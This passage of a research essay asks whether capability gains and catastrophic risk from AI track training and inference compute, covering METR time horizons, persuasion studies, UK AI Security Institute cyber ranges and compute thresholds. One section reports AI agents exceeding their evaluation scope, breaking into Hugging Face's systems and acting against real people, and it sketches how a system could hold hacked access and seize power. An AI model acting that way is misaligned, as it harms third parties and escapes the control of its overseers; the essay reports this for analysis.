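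Predicting how much a given fall in loss will improve a given ability is much harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, and on others it falls before it rises. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge and tries to forecast task performance from richer information than loss alone.

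So loss ranks models trained on the same text fairly well, but researchers often don't know the shape of the curve that connects loss to an ability. Premise 2 holds only if that curve is shallow, at least for the abilities that would make a system dangerous.

### Small errors over long tasks

A model can also gain a lot from a small improvement when a task has many steps. If it completes each step with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

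H = ln s / ln p

At even odds, s is one half.

| Success per step | Steps completed at even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. Raising success per step from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69 steps. The same half-point improvement from 90% adds less than half a step, so compounding does little for a model that still makes frequent mistakes.

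An earlier forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, overstated the effect by calling the improvement exponential. The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that p^t is a polynomial in p, and that the achievable number of steps grows faster than linearly as p rises. Sinha and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic. Starting from a single step, each doubling of the number of steps requires a smaller increase in success per step, from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and then 99%.

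To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models they tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a model helped only marginally.

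The experiment also showed that the formula's assumption of a constant error rate is wrong. The accuracy of the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant error rate would have to fail on about 4.5% of turns to do that badly, far above Qwen3-32B's error rate on the first turn. When the team inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Reasoning models didn't become less accurate in this way, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

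Reasoning models could also handle far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. Their success rates per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that few short tests would reveal.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a business or a cyberattack. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world, where there are more possible actions and some steps are much harder than others. They had at most four model sizes from any one family, too few to fit a scaling law. They also gave no credit for noticing and correcting mistakes, which is how people get through long tasks.

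Toby Ord has used a similar model for AI agents, in which the chance of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under that model, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are only about one seventieth as long as those it can complete half the time. However, in his discussion thread with Tremlett, Ord accepts later work by Gus Hamilton showing that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the 99% lengths differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so very little is known about how far an agent could be trusted with a long task that it must not get wrong.

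### Time horizons and the loss curve

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe its method. METR had 228 software tasks, and typically timed about four attempts at each by software engineers. For 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's figure instead. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, METR fits

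ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster since 2024. METR (January 2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

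From the loss curve, one would expect much slower progress. Suppose, for illustration, that errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss. Doubling the task length would then take about 90 times the effective compute on DeepMind's original exponents. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that takes 1.8 years (ln 90 / ln 12), or 1.6 years on the corrected exponents. At the same growth rate, effective compute grows only 4.3-fold in seven months and 1.8-fold in 89 days.

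A direct measurement suggests that the assumption about step errors is wrong. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Methods hardly varied within a family, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of scale. Time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute, and ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. To produce this result, step errors would have to fall almost as the cube of reducible loss. That could happen, because an agent tends to fail at rare, hard steps that contribute little to average loss.

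The evidence covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families of models. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama ones directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens for the largest models, partly because all the Llama models were trained on the same amount of text, but some flattening remained after an adjustment for this. If the flattening continues, each further doubling of the horizon will take more compute than the last.

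Compute alone can't explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. METR's first paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A model that noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors would have a horizon ten times as long, even if it made errors just as often. Reinforcement learning can teach this kind of recovery without lowering pretraining loss. Ord adds that more spending on inference may have raised METR's results, which don't account for cost.

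The tasks may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, near the bottom of this range, so its successors' first few doublings required less improvement than later ones.

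In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated from scale alone to forecast how often AI-written programs would pass their tests with different amounts of computing power.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% |

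These returns would be poor even if they compounded. If a project needed a series of such programs and every one had to work, a 100,000-fold increase in budget would raise the number it could include, at even odds of success, from 1.6 to 6.6. CSET noted that record pass rates already exceeded all these figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. METR's measured horizons have since risen from minutes to many hours, without any company spending close to a trillion dollars on a training run. The forecast may have been reasonable for scaling with fixed methods, but it poorly predicted what AI models would soon be able to do. CSET also warned that relatively small improvements might unlock risky capabilities.

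### Two scales for the same progress

Progress looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) than on METR's chart. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, much as designers of school exams do. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, according to Epoch AI.

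The two measures give mostly consistent results across models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose from about 126 to 150, and the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 214, or nearly six doublings, so each doubling corresponded to about 4 points. METR later corrected recent horizons downward by up to 20%, which changes this very little. At 14 points a year, horizons should double about every three and a half months, which is close to what METR found.

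Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line on the ability scale can be an exponential in time horizons. People who accept the same test results can therefore cite the index to argue that progress is merely linear or the horizons to argue that it is explosive. Felten's choice between Elo and ExpElo raised the same problem. Time horizons at least use a unit that means something outside AI, unlike points on the index, but nobody has shown that a system with twice the horizon is twice as useful or twice as dangerous.

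The rise in points may also no longer be steady, at least inside one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a study in which METR examined internal data at Anthropic. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the result.

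### The longest measurements

METR's figures become less reliable as horizons grow. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. Few human experts will spend weeks on a task just to provide a time for comparison. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI could flatten again or become steep beyond the roughly 30 hours that the tasks cover.

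In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

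These weaknesses matter because all of METR's original tasks involved software or research, as its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks like these. On tasks that required understanding videos, METR found that the time a person needed poorly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon meant little there.

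Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. He finds that the horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Employees may hand over harder and vaguer work as models improve, which would hold these figures down, and a few months is a short period to measure a trend. But his data come from work that a benchmark leaves out, where instructions are incomplete and nobody has written a program to check the answer.

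## How do dangerous capabilities respond to compute?

Premise 3 is about abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as manipulating people, breaking into computers or making biological weapons. These abilities don't necessarily improve at the same rate as general ability. The clearest evidence on how they change with scale comes from persuasion, because researchers can give models of many sizes the same task and measure how much each one changes people's minds.

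### Persuasion and model size

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on 10 US political issues. They then surveyed 25,982 American adults, some of whom had just read one of the messages. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale.

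Persuasiveness rose by 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). Curved relationships fitted the data no better than this log-linear one. If developers enlarge a model and its training text in proportion, ten times the parameters take a hundred times the compute, so the gain is only about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Larger models seem to have done better mainly because they followed instructions more reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. The best models of the time already had perfect scores, so the team expected further increases in size to add little. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

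Tests that use a single message also understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The study also compared scale with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

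| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
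| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to match the gap between them through scale. Among all the models with their developers' own post-training, scale made no reliable difference (0.32 points per tenfold increase, interval −1.18 to 1.85).

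The team trained a second model to predict how much each candidate reply would change the user's mind, and used it to pick the best one. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train. The chatbot has to write at least 12 replies at every turn, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

### Better than expert persuaders

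Although the returns to scale are poor, AI has already surpassed expert humans at persuasion in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who had a record of persuading others, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

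The AI systems won largely by saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate. Small models can also write much faster than people, so AI may have needed less scale to pass this threshold than its lead over the debaters suggests.

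Among people surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectably different from zero. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

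The participants were also paid and had agreed to talk to a stranger, typically for 14 minutes. A political campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters. It matters less that the effect fades if an AI system needs to persuade one person once, such as an engineer deciding whether to give it access to a computer. The experiments didn't test anyone with that kind of responsibility or training.

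### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In a cyberattack, a small improvement can decide whether the whole operation succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and asks models to take them over. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover, by an Anthropic model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, adds results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

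| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |

Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average and never took over the network. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps and took it over in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier AISI result in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons.

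AISI also plotted the average number of steps against the tokens each model used, up to 100 million per attempt. The models were still making progress at that limit. AISI doesn't give a formula for these curves, but its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on a set of shorter cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used.

To illustrate the safety risk, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase. A model that evaluators had cleared could then cross a risk threshold when given more compute. The extra compute would also be cheap, since attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even if the average cost rose tenfold with another tenfold increase in tokens, an attempt would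 cost about $100.

The slope also depends on the model. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from extra inference compute than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work and stall. A better model may therefore do better both because it is more capable and because it makes better use of extra compute. AISI warns that the pattern may not extend beyond cyber tasks, and that METR's results suggest it may not hold for all software engineering.

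### A harder network

The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders and AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

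Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

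The test conditions make these results less alarming than they first appear. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms. Some of the network's usual protections were also off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and said it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

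Shorter tests show a smaller gap between the models. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol sets of individual challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

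A model that did well on most short challenges failed completely at Zero Energy, while its successor always succeeded. One would expect such a jump on a long task when the model becomes more reliable at individual steps. But the challenges can't measure how much better Astra is at the hardest steps, because a score of 100% may greatly understate the difference. Evasion barely improved, which supports Haigh's caution about networks with an active security team.

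### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Developers also set their own thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only that February.

A model is Critical in cyber if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

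Astra scored 100% on an automated benchmark of known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that details of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In expert assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

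Irregular agreed that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's result and the other test's result can both be true if Irregular's targets were harder, or if the two tests defined "hardened" differently. Nobody can place the threshold at a particular amount of compute, but the classification still led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

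### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much less informative about the effect of scale. A randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work compared those who had help from mid-2025 AI models with those who didn't, and found no significant difference in how many completed the whole series of tasks. To measure the effect of scale, the trial would also have had to compare models trained with different amounts of compute, on the same tasks and with the same post-training.

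Developers' judgements have the same limitation. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a yes-or-no judgement about one model, so it can't show how much difference the next tenfold increase in compute would make.

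The trial's result may also be weak evidence about newer models or people with more training. If novices fail because they lack hands-on practice, improved written advice might not help them much. A trained biologist stuck on a design problem could gain a lot from the same advice.

### Does any evidence isolate compute?

Two sets of results come close to isolating the effect of compute, and both show roughly logarithmic returns. In the persuasion experiments, the open models with identical chat training spanned nearly four orders of magnitude of training compute. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models came from only two families, Qwen and Llama, which differ in their training data. In AISI's work on token budgets, the model stayed the same while its inference compute increased.

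Nobody has published a similar comparison for the models that passed the cyber thresholds. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This suggests that a developer can produce a dangerous capability without aiming for it. But those improvements could have come from more compute, better data or better reinforcement learning.

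Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 models, so outsiders can't work out how much each of these contributed. McGuinness, in *A Preview of Claude Mythos*, notes that Anthropic keeps its training information secret. He gives the model's size as 10 trillion parameters, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and training compute can't be calculated from parameter count alone.

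A chart that gives each named model one level of training compute would also miss changes between versions of that model. The newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3, a difference that could easily be chance. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that capability can jump between versions in this way without a new release.

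For cyber, we can't estimate b, the gain from each tenfold increase in training compute, or G, the remaining gap, although developers have already closed that gap on some tests. Slow returns don't protect against a threshold that models have already passed, so the argument from logarithmic returns can apply only to thresholds they haven't reached.

### Serious harm and existential danger

AI agents have already caused harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI later recreated the test conditions with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests.

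AISI had a similar failure, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It paused its riskiest tests after the incident. OpenAI says AISI told it about 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models.

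People have also used AI in deliberate attacks. Separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Neither report says how much of the work the AI did or whether the attackers could have managed without it.

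These cases show that agents can cause serious harm, even when nobody has told them to, but not that they pose an existential danger. The victims could investigate and repair their systems, and no AI system gained lasting control of anything important. To threaten humanity's future through hacking, a system would have to keep its access while skilled people tried to remove it, and then turn that access into power that nobody could take back. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so even the most impressive cyber result of 2026 didn't test whether a system could keep its access against them.

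Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a sceptical argument based on GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but whose launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that releasing a model with such scores leads to immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about later models, partly because public versions usually have safeguards that evaluators remove, and partly because attackers may take time to learn how to use a new tool.

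### Compute as a measure of risk

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that these thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail.

Her main reason is that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Better data, post-training and longer reasoning can make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. The language model Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, about 22 times as many. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators have no clear basis for choosing 10^25 over another number. And the laws don't specify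 exactly which operations count towards the total, which leaves loopholes.

The persuasion experiments support her. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. With a method for picking its best replies, it was about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, which the team estimated was well above the threshold. However, political persuasion may be unusually easy for small models, and none of this evidence suggests that a model of that size could take over Zero Energy.

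Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and a risk index that combines several measures instead of using compute alone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a problem that a moving threshold would address. It projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators may not have enough staff to examine them all, and many of their developers may face rules intended for much riskier systems.

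*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the thresholds as one imperfect tool among many. Compute correlates with capability, and regulators can quantify it more easily than most other inputs, so it can serve as a first filter to pick out models whose capabilities need closer testing. Heim and Koessler think effective compute might eventually be a better measure, and they want regulators to combine compute with capability tests or the number of users.

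Hooker's evidence doesn't refute this more modest claim. A filter can be useful even if it flags many harmless models, because later tests will clear them. It is more serious for the filter to miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, and this becomes more likely as developers learn to get more ability out of less training compute.

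## How much more compute can be added?

Premise 4 concerns N, the number of tenfold increases in compute that developers can still afford. Timing matters as well as cost. If a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase, and developers multiply their compute by g every year, the score rises by b log₁₀ g points a year. The score rises steadily only while compute keeps multiplying. If developers instead added the same amount every year, going from one year's worth to ten would take nine years, and the next tenfold increase would take another ninety.

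### Growth so far

GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Dividing by Ord's figure of 70 times the compute per generation gives about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and about 4 × 10^21 for GPT-2, released in 2019. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 in a little over two years, or about fourfold growth a year. Larger runs may have followed, but outsiders know little about the training of closed models since early 2025.

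Growth rates over longer periods are similar. Epoch AI found that compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. The next table compares that pace with the growth developers could expect if some of its causes stopped.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 years |
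| Training compute of leading models since 2018 | 4.2 times | 1.6 years |
| The same, if runs stopped getting longer | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 times | 8.8 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each year since 2018, developers have used chips 1.41 times as fast as the year before, used 1.69 times as many of them, and run them for 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in compute, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips for the rest.

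More chips and longer runs both cost money. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). At that rate, the cost rises tenfold every 2.6 years. These estimates spread the price of the hardware over its working life, so they are much lower than the cost of building the data centre.

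Of the three sources of growth, longer training runs are likely to run out first. GPT-4 may have taken about 100 days to train. If training time grows by a factor of 1.53 a year, a 100-day run becomes a year-long one in about three years, which adds only about half an order of magnitude of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. A developer who starts a two-year run commits to methods that competitors will have improved on long before it finishes. Once training time stops rising, developers have to buy hardware faster or accept slower growth in compute.

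### Power, chips and building time

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030. It estimated the limit from each possible bottleneck separately:

| Bottleneck | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
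| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computation | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Epoch AI made the estimate. The limit in the last row arises because a model's layers run in sequence, so each training step takes a minimum time however many chips a developer owns. Developers can compensate by processing more text in each step, but only up to a point. The range for data is wide partly because it includes images, video and repeated text, which may be less useful than new text.

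Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and 400 times as much as Grok 4.

The power needed for training would grow more slowly than the compute. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, however, chips should do about four times as much work per watt, less precise arithmetic should double that, and the run would be spread over three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times the power of the Llama cluster, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is delivering several gigawatts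 to one place, when even the largest aluminium smelters use only about one.

Developers have added capacity quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, a 6-gigawatt run would use half of its capacity. The local grid often can't supply enough power for the largest sites. Developers can add their own generators, and xAI's first Colossus supercomputer relied on mobile ones, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. They can also split a run between sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

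Chip supply is growing, but more slowly than it was. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. The combined computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. If the 2.5-fold growth continues, total sales will pass the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2027.

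Memory could limit how much compute can be added. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the fast memory attached to AI chips made up 63% of the cost of their components by 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. In 2024 Epoch AI had already named memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to the processor, as the main constraints on production. Supply can still jump when a new product arrives. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

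Construction takes long enough that the capacity available in 2028 is already partly visible. Builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), but the most recent US power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took about five. Epoch AI's satellite images and planning documents show that the capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The current leader, Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching about 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

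These figures allow a rough check on the 2024 estimate. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a 100-day run using every chip in Colossus 2 would total about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would reach only about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, so the hardware is ahead of the trend. A run on Hyperion could reach about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 7.6 × 10^28 in 300. So 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 looks physically achievable, but it would take a larger site than any planned for early 2028, or several sites together.

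It is less certain that anyone will use so much hardware for one run, because training competes with customers for chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them seems to grow about tenfold. By May 2026, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A company that reserved all its chips for a year of training would give up the revenue from serving customers, which currently pays for much of the expansion. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each account for roughly a third of AI power use.

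### What the next steps cost

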